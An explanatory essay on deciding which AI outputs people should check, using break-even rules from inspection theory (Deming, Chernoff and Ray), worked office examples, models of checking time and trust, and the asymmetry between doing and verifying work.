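# Deciding which AI outputs people should check, by the cost of checking and the cost of error

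## Why people cannot check everything AI produces

AI systems now write code, summarise meetings, copy figures from forms and draft legal documents faster than people can read the results. Some of the results are wrong, so an organisation that relies on them has to decide which ones a person should look at and how closely. This decision is called routing. For each output, or each kind of output, someone chooses whether it goes to a person, to an automated check or straight into use. A check is any examination of an output to find out whether it is right, and a human check is one that a person carries out.

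An organisation's reviewers can handle a single output in four ways. They can read it before anyone acts on it. They can read it afterwards, which helps if there is still time to undo the damage. They can read only a random sample, from which they learn something about the outputs as a whole but very little about any particular output outside the sample. Or they can leave it unread, which may be the right policy when there are enough outputs and mistakes do little enough harm.

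Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a related distinction between real-time and systemic human oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm; their example is a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people monitor many results over days or weeks, then retrain the system or redesign the work around it. A monthly review of error rates comes too late to help a patient whose report was wrong, while a radiologist who reads one report at a time may never notice that the system is slowly getting worse.

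### One company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. It is less certain how much of the rise AI caused (the paper's main estimate is a factor of about 1.5), but reviewers had more work whatever the cause.

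Across the company, the volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the pool of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume 3.1 times as large.

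Most of the decline was in the more careful kind of review. The share of pull requests in which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer can read carefully and approve without writing anything. Still, it looks like reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for close reading, and either approved the extra pull requests without it or never saw them. Close review also didn't get faster. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

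The study's main evidence on whether the code got worse is reverts, changes that undo an earlier change and so are a rough sign that something bad got through. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests did, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and claim no more than that, which seems right. Many of the old reviews may have caught little, so that the company lost little by dropping them. Or there may be defects that nobody has found, which is also to be expected with fewer people looking. Reverts cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because a team only reverts a mistake it has noticed. They also don't capture code that works today but will be very hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with uncapped AI budgets and many new projects. How to divide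 scarce human attention across AI output is still an open question, according to the study.

Public code shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate held steady throughout. They typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with traces of AI, and the median gap was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for much of it.

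### Why hiring more reviewers is only a partial answer

People can check every AI output only if the number of outputs times the reviewer time each one needs fits within the reviewer time available (Naito, 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). Otherwise, some outputs go unread or each gets a less thorough review, and more errors slip past either way. Patent offices provide some evidence of less thorough review. Naito cites a study of examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

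Naito's examples of rising load come from places where anyone may submit work. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. The preprint server arXiv now limits each submitter to two papers a month. If the reviewing load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption, and Naito says he has not fitted his model to data. The calculation also applies less to an ordinary firm, which can decide how much AI work to commission. But a firm whose AI output doubles every year will still become overloaded if it doubles its reviewers only once.

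Experienced reviewers may also become scarcer just as demand for them grows, if an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu is right. In the model, which Murray describes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to judge. People learn to judge work largely through experience, which they used to get in junior jobs whose tasks AI is starting to take over.

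### Checking is a different job from making

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, argues that checking work is a different task from doing it, not just a quicker version. Feigh's opinion article *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), which draws on decades of research into people working with automation, uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy people spend finding out whether an AI's answer is accurate and appropriate.

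Her central point is that a checker does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take. Someone writing a summary of a contract has a fair idea of when it is finished, because it covers the clauses it needed to cover. Someone checking the summary has no obvious point at which to stop. An error could be a wrong date or a missing clause, and looking for the first does not help to find the second. After ten minutes without finding anything, the checker cannot tell whether the summary is correct or has a mistake further down. Even after finding an error, the checker cannot simply stop, since the correction needs checking too and there may be a second error.

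Feigh adds that people can lack the motivation to check. Writing something produces visible progress, whereas an hour of checking may show only that nothing was wrong, and people whose system usually performs well can gradually become less vigilant. She draws on other people's studies and reports no new measurements, and she does not claim that every use of AI carries the same burden. Her argument matters for estimating how much work checking takes, because the length of a check is partly the reviewer's decision. A reviewer can spend two minutes or forty on the same document, with different chances of finding anything.

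The harm from skipping a check also tends to fall on somebody else. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the company filings behind it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 minutes more but leaves the two wrong figures in the brief, and whoever relies on them will have to deal with the consequences later. An organisation that records only speed will therefore tend to reward people for not checking.

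### Two costs on a graph, and what the graph leaves out

The consultant John D. Cook offers a useful first way to sort AI tasks in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025). He draws a graph with the cost of an error on the horizontal axis and the cost of validation, or finding out whether the output is right, on the vertical.

Image generation goes in the bottom left corner, because a bad picture usually does little harm and a glance is enough to judge it. Text-to-speech goes somewhere in the lower half, because a person has to listen to the recording, which takes time but little effort. How far right it goes depends on the audience. A listener may not mind a mispronounced word in an email that a computer reads aloud, but may be angry to discover that a caller who seemed human is a machine. Code can go anywhere. Experienced programmers who ask for code they could have written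 themselves should find its mistakes fairly easily. Code that a non-programmer generates for a safety-critical system goes at the top right, where errors are serious and checking is difficult. Cook advises moving out of that corner by making errors less harmful or checks easier.

The graph shows clearly that the same tool can need very different treatment depending on who uses it. Furze (2026), in *Cost versus Catchability in AI Use*, makes a similar point about documents, which can move to the right on the graph after they are written. An error in a rough internal paper does little harm at first, but it can do more if someone forwards the paper to the board.

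But two tasks at the same point on the graph can still need different handling. Suppose each costs a dollar to check and $200 when it goes wrong, but the AI gets one wrong one time in ten and the other one time in a hundred thousand. Checking every output is sensible for the first task and close to pointless for the second. Cook brought in the error rate five months later in *Automation and Validation* (2025), observing that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable, provided there is a way to identify the other 10%.

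AI error rates vary widely even within one line of work. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document task from financial services. All four copied fixed fields out of fund documents without a mistake. When they reconciled an account balance against a list of transactions, they were right about 80% of the time on average, ranging from 32% for the worst model to 99% for the best. Most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, so the perfect score probably overstates the models' accuracy. An office needs the error rate for its own tool on its own task, which it cannot infer from AI's general reputation for handling paperwork well.

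The other missing quantity is how likely the checker is to notice an error. Furze calls this catchability and plots it against the cost of an error in a different graph. His example is a contract that lacks a clause limiting liability. A commercial solicitor who compares it clause by clause with the firm's standard contract will very probably notice the gap. A small-business owner who asked a chatbot for the contract to avoid legal fees will almost certainly miss it, because he does not know the clause should be there. Furze's graph has no axis for the cost of checking, so neither graph is enough alone. The detection rate, d, is the share of the wrong outputs examined that the checker recognizes as wrong, and it is often well below 100%.

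### The quantities, and an office to try them on

The error rate, p, is the share of outputs of a given kind that are wrong before anyone checks them. The cost of a check, c, is the reviewer time and any other expense of examining one output.

The cost of an error, L, is the loss from one wrong output that somebody uses, minus what it would have cost to repair had a check caught it. The repair cost is subtracted because someone still has to fix an error that a check catches. If a wrong invoice costs $540 to sort out after payment and $40 to correct beforehand, then catching it saves $500, so L is $500.

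Multiplying p by L gives the expected loss from leaving an output unchecked. If one invoice in fifty is wrong in this way and each such error costs $500, the expected loss is $10 an invoice. This is an average over many invoices, most of which lose nothing.

Suppose an office uses AI for four streams of work. Reviewer time costs $1 a minute, and the reviewers do not have time to check all 7,250 outputs each week.

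| Stream | Outputs per week | Error rate (p) | Cost of an error (L) | Time to check one | Cost of a check (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | 2,000 | 5% | $5 | 3 minutes | $3 |
| B. Form extractions | 5,000 | 0.5% | $200 | 1 minute | $1 |
| C. Payment changes | 200 | 2% | $10,000 | 15 minutes | $15 |
| D. Regulatory memos | 50 | 20% | $20,000 | 180 minutes | $180 |

A form extraction copies details from a form into a database. A payment change alters how much the office pays someone or which account it pays, so an error can send money to the wrong account. The regulatory memos advise the office on what the law requires of it. Checking one takes three hours because the checker has to go back to the rules.

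The numbers are round and rest on the assumption that all outputs in a stream are equally likely to be wrong and all errors in it cost the same, which is never quite true in real work. On Cook's graph, the meeting summaries would be near the bottom left and the memos at the top right. The form extractions cost less to check than the summaries and contain errors a tenth as often, but each error costs forty times as much.

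## The break-even rule for a single check

The table has enough information for a first answer about which of the office's four streams people should check. For each stream, we compare the average cost of an output with a check to the average cost without one.

Suppose a reviewer who never misses an error examines an output. The office pays c for the reviewer's time whether or not anything is wrong. On the share p of occasions when the output is wrong, it also pays for a repair. If a repair costs r, the average cost is c + p × r. Without the check, a correct output costs nothing and a wrong one costs L + r, because L is the loss from an error after subtracting the repair. The average cost is then p × (L + r). The term p × r appears in both totals and cancels, so checking is cheaper when

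p × L > c

Dividing both sides by L gives p > c / L. c / L is the break-even error rate, at which a check costs as much as it saves. For the invoices with an expected loss of $10 each, any check that costs less than $10 is worth doing.

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error and raises no false alarms. If the reviewer notices only a share d of the errors, the saving shrinks to p × d × L. The rule also assumes that the office cares only about its average cost, which is reasonable for $200 errors but less so for an error that could close the business. It assumes that nobody can tell beforehand which outputs in a stream are risky. The assumption that causes the most trouble is that the office knows p and that p will be the same next week.

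Since every output in a stream has the same p, L and c, the rule gives the same answer for all of them. The office should check the whole stream or none of it. If it checks n outputs out of N, its total cost is

n × c + (N − n) × p × L = N × p × L + n × (c − p × L)

Each extra check changes the total by the same amount, c − p × L. The total is therefore lowest when the office checks every output if that amount is negative, and none if it is positive. Chernoff and Ray (1965), in *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan*, start from this formula for batches of factory goods, then drop the assumption that p is known.

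| Stream | Expected loss if unchecked (p × L) | Cost of a check (c) | Error rate (p) | Break-even error rate (c / L) | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | $0.25 | $3 | 5% | 60% | No |
| B. Form extractions | $1 | $1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | Either |
| C. Payment changes | $200 | $15 | 2% | 0.15% | Yes |
| D. Regulatory memos | $4,000 | $180 | 20% | 0.9% | Yes |

Checking all 2,000 meeting summaries would cost $6,000 a week and prevent $500 of losses, so they fail the test by a wide margin even though they are wrong ten times as often as the form extractions. The payment changes pass easily, and checking them would still save money if the error rate were a tenth of the estimate. The office's figures for p and L are probably rough, but three of the four answers would stay the same even if those figures were far off.

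The form extractions are exactly at break-even, so a small change in p changes whether they are worth checking, but a wrong decision costs little. If the true error rate is 0.6% and the office checks nothing, it loses $1,000 a week more than it would by checking all 5,000. Leaving the memos unchecked would cost it $191,000 a week more than checking them.

### Deming's rule for factory parts

The best-known version of the rule comes from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Deming asked whether a factory should inspect the parts it receives from a supplier. He wrote k1 for the cost of inspecting one part and k2 for the cost of taking apart, repairing, reassembling and retesting a finished product that contains a bad part. The factory should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above k1/k2, and none if it is below.

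SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of the book's examples. In the first, a company makes televisions from integrated circuits. Testing a circuit costs $0.30 and repairing a television with a bad circuit costs $30, so testing breaks even when 1% of circuits are bad. Only 0.015% were bad, so testing a circuit saved less than half a cent in repairs on average. The company still tested every circuit, losing about 29.6 cents on each and nearly $18 on each television, which had 60 circuits.

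The second example is a department store where work passes from one area to another. Inspecting a transaction cost $0.25, and correcting a mistake further along cost $500 on average, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual error rate was 0.1%, which gave an unchecked transaction an expected loss of $0.50, twice the cost of inspecting it. The store therefore did best to inspect every transaction. Whether an error rate is low enough to skip inspection depends on both costs.

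The calculation was easier in Deming's setting than it is in most offices. He considered one kind of part at a time and assumed that replacements were available. He also assumed that the factory tests each finished product before it leaves, and that the product fails exactly when the part is bad. The final test therefore catches every bad part that got into a product, at a cost the factory knows. An office may never discover that a meeting summary is wrong, and it may not discover a wrong payment change until a supplier asks where its money is. Even for factories, Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's logic but doubts that anyone can put a good number on the cost of letting a bad part through, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

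Emmanuel Papadakis (1985), in *The Deming Inspection Criterion for Choosing Zero or 100 Percent Inspection*, compared the rule with several cases from manufacturing. In those cases, what manufacturers did matched the rule, and full inspection had saved money where the rule called for it. A few examples can show that the rule is usable in a real factory, but not how often factories follow it. Deming hoped that suppliers would improve until their customers could stop inspecting everything, but in several of the cases this had not happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. Similarly, before the office could stop checking the regulatory memos, a better AI would have to reduce their error rate from 20% to below 0.9%, a factor of more than 22.

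### When the error rate is unknown or unstable

The rule applies to a process in statistical control, meaning its error rate varies no more than it would by chance. Factories check this with a control chart, which plots the share of bad items over time and marks limits that chance variation rarely crosses. Papadakis calls it a critical assumption that the inspector receives no material made while the process was out of control.

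SPC for Excel cautions that even under "no inspection," the factory still has to inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is in control. Likewise, an office that doesn't routinely check its meeting summaries should still read a few regularly, or it won't know when its estimate of p is out of date.

An AI system's error rate can change abruptly if the vendor replaces the underlying model or a client redesigns a form. Ahuja found large differences between models on the same reconciliation task, so a change of model could easily move a stream's error rate across its break-even rate.

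If the error rate is fixed and known, checking a sample doesn't help a reviewer decide what to do with the rest of the batch. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 of the week's 5,000 form extractions and finds four errors, where one would be usual. If errors arise independently at a fixed 0.5%, the other 4,800 extractions still contain 24 errors on average, just as they would if the reviewer had found none. Alexander Mood proved this in 1943. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, defends the result against two writers who had taken it to mean that a sample contains no information about its batch. Barnett explains that the sample does contain some information, because it raises the best estimate for the whole batch from 25 errors to 28. But the increase comes entirely from the errors already found, so it shouldn't affect the decision whether to inspect the remainder.

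Most people who found four errors would suspect that something had gone wrong with the AI that week. They may well be right, but then the error rate isn't fixed, and sampling can be worthwhile after all. Suppose the form extractions still average 0.5% wrong, but the error rate is 0.1% in nine good weeks out of ten and 4.1% in the one bad week. Checking everything costs $5,000 a week, and checking nothing costs the same on average, with about four-fifths of that coming from the bad weeks.

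The reviewer could instead read 200 extractions at random and read the rest only if at least two are wrong. In a good week the reviewer almost always stops after spending $200, and the errors in the unread extractions cost about $960. In a bad week the reviewer almost always reads all 5,000. The policy costs about $1,600 a week on average, including the occasional week when the sample misleads. It comfortably beats both extremes because the sample usually shows which kind of week it is.

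Chernoff and Ray treat the case where nobody knows a batch's error rate, p, at the start. Each inspection may remove a defect, and it also improves the estimate of p. In their plan, the inspector examines items one at a time and, after each, compares the number of defects so far with a limit. If the number is at or below the limit, the inspector stops and sends out the remaining items unchecked; otherwise, the inspector continues. The limit never falls as the inspection goes on, and it usually has to rise, because two defects are less alarming in the first thousand items than in the first ten.

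R. E. Barlow and X. Zhang criticized Deming's rule on related grounds in *A Critique of Deming's Discussion of Acceptance Sampling Procedures* (1984), and later published a Bayesian analysis of the same inspection problem. A Bayesian analysis starts from a range of plausible error rates and narrows it as results come in, so sampling is useful in a way that it isn't under a rule that assumes a single known rate.

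Very rare errors need a different policy. Baudin imagines a factory that has received a million parts from one supplier, three of them bad, and now gets a thousand more each day. A day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of containing no bad parts. Inspecting 260 of the thousand and finding nothing raises that only to 99.7%, so sampling gives almost no protection against a stray defect. But a bad part would be so unlikely at the old rate that Baudin would take even one as a sign that the supplier's process had changed, and would inspect every part until he was confident it had recovered. The office could use the same policy for a very accurate stream. In a stream with 5% errors, one mistake is only weak evidence of a change, so the office would have to wait for a number of mistakes that chance rarely produces at that rate before checking everything.

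### How long a check should take

The rule so far treats c as fixed, so the office decides only whether to check. In practice, the office also has to decide how thorough the check should be.

The same rule applies to each increase in thoroughness. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) applies it to chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, with several checks at different prices. A more expensive check is worthwhile if its extra cost is no more than the number of extra errors it catches multiplied by the cost of each error. Suppose a $5 glance catches half the errors in payment changes and the $15 comparison catches nine-tenths. The extra $10 prevents another 0.02 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $80 of losses, so the more thorough check is worthwhile.

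In such a chain, even a perfect check leaves some errors behind, because the checks in Anand and Singh's model examine the work an agent inherits and cannot catch a mistake the agent then adds. A cheap automated test may also depend on a tool that has stopped working properly without anyone noticing. In the simplest case Anand and Singh solve, the cheap test is the best choice only while the chance of such a failure seems low enough. Beyond that point, the best choice is a more expensive check, or no check if none of those is worth its cost. They support this with mathematics and simulations of the same model, so it remains unclear how often real checks deteriorate in this way.

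Lijo considers a reviewer who can buy checking by the minute. The model treats checking as a search for a single hidden error, and it borrows from the theory that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If an error is there, each further minute of looking has the same chance of finding it, given that the earlier minutes did not. With t for the minutes spent and s for the average time it takes to find an error that is there, the detection rate is

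d = 1 − e^(−t/s)

If s is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10, and 95% in 15. Each extra minute increases the share found by less than the minute before, but always increases it.

It is simplest to measure all costs in minutes, which at the office's rate of $1 a minute are also dollars. The check costs t. An error exists and escapes with probability p × e^(−t/s), so the average cost, leaving repairs aside, is

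t + p × L × e^(−t/s)

One more minute of checking adds 1 to the first term and takes about (p × L / s) × e^(−t/s) off the second. The reviewer should continue until the saving from another minute has fallen to 1. Solving for t gives the cheapest checking time:

t = s × ln(p × L / s)

At the start of a check, the saving from a minute of checking is p × L / s. Checking is worthwhile only if this is above 1, which means p must be above s / L. This is the break-even rule with the average search time in place of the fixed cost of a check.

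In Lijo's illustration, the average search time is 5 minutes. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and loses 600 minutes later if the reviewer misses it, so L is 590 minutes. The threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the checking time that minimizes the expected total time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about 9 minutes. The same formulas give the other rows below.

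| Error rate (p) | Cheapest checking time | Errors caught (d) | Drafts with an escaped error | Checking time plus expected loss, before repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% | 20.8 minutes |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% | 13.9 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% | 9.3 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% | 5.8 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |

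The fourth column shows that, surprisingly, the share of drafts that go out with an error doesn't change as the AI improves from 20% wrong to 1% wrong. The reviewer checks each draft until the chance of an escaped error falls to 0.85%, when another minute stops being worth its cost. A worse draft takes longer to reach that point, but the point depends only on s and L. A better AI therefore saves reviewer time, which accounts for the office's gain in the last column. It doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error until p falls below the threshold and the reviewer stops checking altogether.

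Checking time depends on the logarithm of the error rate p, so each tenfold fall in p saves the same amount of time, about 2.3 × s (here 11.5 minutes), as long as p stays above the threshold. If errors were ten times as harmful, the threshold would be just under 0.1%, and going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would save as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%.

Fewer errors will escape if s falls or L rises, though an office would rather see s fall. If better source links halved the average search time to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would halve too. At a 5% error rate, the reviewer would spend about 6 minutes instead of 9 and let through half as many errors. When the error rate is close to the threshold, faster searching can make the check longer. At a 1% error rate, for example, the best checking time rises from under a minute to about two minutes, because a proper search is now worth the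 time.

Checking a regulatory memo is fairly well described as a search with no natural end, because the problem could be an exception that the memo never mentions. But a reviewer checking a form extraction with twelve fields is finished after carefully comparing all twelve. A fixed c describes that kind of check better, and no minimum level of missed errors remains once the reviewer has covered everything.

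### Trusting the AI too much or too little

How long a reviewer spends checking depends on the error rate they expect. If the true rate is 10%, the lowest-cost checking time with Lijo's numbers is 12.3 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the rate fivefold, at 2%, checks for 4.3 minutes, which is about 8 minutes too short, while one who overestimates it fivefold, at 50%, checks for 20.4 minutes, about 8 minutes too long.

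The trusting reviewer saves those 8 minutes but lets errors through in 4.2% of drafts instead of 0.85%. The extra errors waste an average of 20 minutes a draft, for a net loss of 12. The suspicious reviewer spends 8 minutes too many and saves about 4 by avoiding errors, for a net loss of 4. The trusting reviewer loses more because the chance of finding an error is greatest early in the search, so the 8 minutes skipped would have caught many more errors than the 8 minutes added.

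Lijo gives the loss as s × (m − 1 − ln m) when the true error rate is m times what the reviewer believes and the reviewer still does some checking. For a tenfold mistake, the loss is 33.5 minutes a draft if the reviewer trusts too much and about 7 minutes if the reviewer trusts too little. Lijo therefore advises erring on the side of paranoia.

The advice applies only if the AI is wrong often enough to need checking. If only 0.2% of drafts are wrong, the best policy is not to check them, and a reviewer who believes the error rate is even lower loses nothing. A reviewer who believes 2% are wrong spends 4.3 minutes checking each draft and saves well under a minute's worth of errors, so overestimating the error rate is the worse mistake here. At error rates in the middle of the range, the harm from underestimating is also limited. If 5% of drafts are wrong and the reviewer thinks only 0.5% are,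 the reviewer doesn't check at all and loses about 16 minutes. An even lower estimate wouldn't increase that loss.

Misjudging the loss from an error has the same effect as misjudging its likelihood. The formula for checking time contains p and L only as a product, so a reviewer who counts only a tenth of the loss will check as little as one who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are. The first reviewer may understand the AI perfectly well. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker and an institution with different stakes. In their illustration, the institution has more to lose from a failure, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Handing the task to the AI can then suit the worker and harm the institution. They chose the numbers to make the effect visible, so the example shows that this can happen but not how common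 it is. Telling such a worker the AI's true error rate would not be enough, because the worker also needs a reason to care about the rest of the loss.

### What depends on the shape of the search

Some of these results hold only if detection follows the exponential curve, which real searches may not do. A reviewer might find the obvious errors in the first minute and then face only subtle ones, or might need ten minutes to understand a document before noticing any errors. Lijo tried one curve of each kind. Under both, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed as the AI improved.

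Huang and colleagues use a different detection curve, which for a reviewer who needs 5 minutes to find half the errors is 1 − 1/(1 + t/5). It rises quickly at first and then flattens out more than the exponential does. With L still at 590 minutes, the same cost calculation gives about 19 minutes of checking when 20% of drafts are wrong and 7 minutes when 5% are. Errors escape in 4.1% of drafts in the first case and 2.1% in the second. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile is still 0.85%, but above that threshold, cutting the AI's error rate to a quarter halves the escaped errors instead of leaving them unchanged, as it did under the exponential curve.

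The result also depends on the reviewer reading for the full planned time. A reviewer who stops at the first error lets through slightly more errors as the AI gets better. Lijo calculates that such a reviewer lets errors through in 0.60% of drafts when 30% are wrong to begin with, and in 0.84% when 2% are.

Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, over-trust can make the work faster but never slower, and the result worse but never better. This is because a reviewer who thinks errors are rarer never has reason to check for longer, and a shorter check never catches more. The exact size of the loss, however, holds only for the exponential curve. Lijo tested the model with AI reviewers, so it is still unknown which curve people follow when they check an AI's work.

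## What makes an output cheap or expensive to check

Lijo's formula gives the best length for a check once the reviewer knows s, the average search time. It doesn't explain why s might be thirty seconds for one document and three hours for another.

We can compare the cost of checking two outputs fairly only if the checks are equally thorough. We therefore define the cost of a check, c, as what the office spends to examine one output closely enough to catch a stated share of the errors. Under the exponential curve, catching nine errors in ten takes about 2.3 × s. If s is 5 minutes and reviewer time costs $1 a minute, c is about $11.50, plus any other expenses, such as a database fee. The cost c covers only checking and excludes the other human effort that *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) identifies in AI-assisted work, which is telling the AI what to do, dividing the job into pieces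 and correcting the results.

A task can be hard to do but easy to check, or the reverse. Liang gives the examples of a new algorithm, which is hard to write but can be checked with a set of tests, and a standard report, which is routine for an AI to write but which a person still has to read. Checking professional work usually takes a substantial fraction of the time needed to do it. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of tasks drawn from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that a task takes an expert seven hours on average and that comparing finished versions of one takes over an hour. Lijo uses GDPval averages of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the result. At those averages, even an AI that never made a mistake would speed the work up less than fourfold if a person reviewed everything.

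The AI's accuracy doesn't directly change c either. Comparing all twelve fields of a form extraction takes a reviewer a minute whether one extraction in twenty is wrong or one in two hundred. Accuracy does affect how many outputs are worth checking, and Ahuja argues that a firm should care less about accuracy than about the share of output that a person still has to inspect. Higher accuracy could also raise c indirectly. Naito points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a reviewer may need more time to catch the same share in very accurate output.

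### Easier than the work, as hard, or harder

The AI researcher Jason Wei uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025) also gives examples of tasks where checking is as hard as doing the task, or harder.

| Checking, compared with doing | Wei's examples | What the checker has to do |
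|---|---|---|
| Much easier | A sudoku or crossword; a question whose answer takes hundreds of web pages to find | See whether the answer fits the rules or clues |
| About the same | The sum of two 900-digit numbers; some data-processing programs | Go through the same steps again |
| Harder | An essay full of factual claims; a new diet | Find evidence that the output doesn't contain |

Much of the difference in checking effort comes from where the evidence is. A finished sudoku contains everything the checker needs to confirm that each row, column and box has the digits 1 to 9. By contrast, an essay's writer can put down a date from memory in seconds, but the checker has to find a source for it. If an essay makes 40 factual claims and each takes four minutes to trace, the check takes 160 minutes, however long the essay took to write. For Wei's example of a diet, "eat only bison and broccoli",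 the evidence doesn't exist yet, and producing it would take years.

The break-even rule compares c only with p × L, so it leaves out the cost of doing the task. But that cost sometimes limits c. If a question has one right answer, a reviewer can work it out independently and compare, so checking a sum costs at most slightly more than doing it. This doesn't work for an essay, because a second essay on the same subject wouldn't show whether the facts in the first were right.

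An easy check may also miss some of the ways an output can fail. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly, though it takes engineers years to build. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but it is much harder to find out whether strangers can read private messages, and a site with that flaw can appear to work perfectly.

Wei also proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Much of today's training consists of letting a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check. According to Wei, this works best when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the answer's quality, and answers are easy to rank. People often disagree about what makes a professional document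 good. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts compare pieces of work from their own occupation, two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

If Wei is right, p and c will tend to go together, because AI will become reliable first on tasks that are easy to check, leaving the remaining errors concentrated where checking takes more effort. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to grade. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people rarely build hard-to-grade benchmarks to compare them with.

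### Preparation that makes later checks cheaper

Wei observes that some work beforehand can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition maths problem at a glance. With good test cases, a programmer can test code by running it instead of reading it. Some preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles most answers, but the checker still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

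If preparation costs F, serves n outputs and reduces the cost of each check to v, the cost per output is v + F / n. Preparation is therefore most attractive for large, repetitive streams. At $1 a check, checking the office's form extractions exactly breaks even. Suppose the office pays $5,000 for a screen that shows each extracted field beside the part of the form it came from, and this halves the checking time. The break-even error rate falls to 0.25%, so it is now worth checking all 5,000 extractions. Each week, this costs $2,500 and prevents $5,000 of losses, so the screen pays for itself in two weeks. However, if the office had been leaving the extractions unread, its reviewers now have about 42 more hours of work a week.

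Citations also make factual claims faster to check. If every claim in the 40-claim essay linked to the exact passage that supports it, and each comparison took a minute, checking the essay would take 40 minutes instead of 160. But citations only help a reviewer check what the text contains, so they won't reveal that a regulatory memo has left out an exception to a rule.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) extends the idea to whole arguments. Scientists writing a paper start with a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind, then flatten it into prose. A reviewer has to find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the unstated assumptions, and test whether the evidence supports the claims. Every later reader who wants to check the paper has to repeat this work. Ma proposes a "blueprint", a separate record in which the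 author lists the claims and links each one to its support.

The time a blueprint saves depends on how many people use it for checking. If it takes three hours to make and spares each checker one hour, it saves time overall only from the fourth checker on. A published paper may well have that many checkers, but each of the office's memos has only one reviewer. Ma has built only a prototype and accepts that making a good blueprint takes expert judgment. When an AI writes both the memo and the blueprint, the reviewer also has to check the links, because a claim can be linked to a real paragraph that doesn't support it.

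### Whether checking is easier in general

Many people believe that work is generally easier to check than to do, so they hope that humans will be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Critics reply that this belief rests on a biased selection of problems.

The intuition that checking is easier than solving comes in large part from computer science, where most researchers believe that P is not equal to NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. If the conjecture is true, some of those problems are much harder to solve than to check. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture is no reason to think that checking is easy for other problems.

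The critics also give the counterexample of writing a computer program that eventually stops. The task is trivial, since a program with a single instruction will do. But checking the result is impossible in general, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

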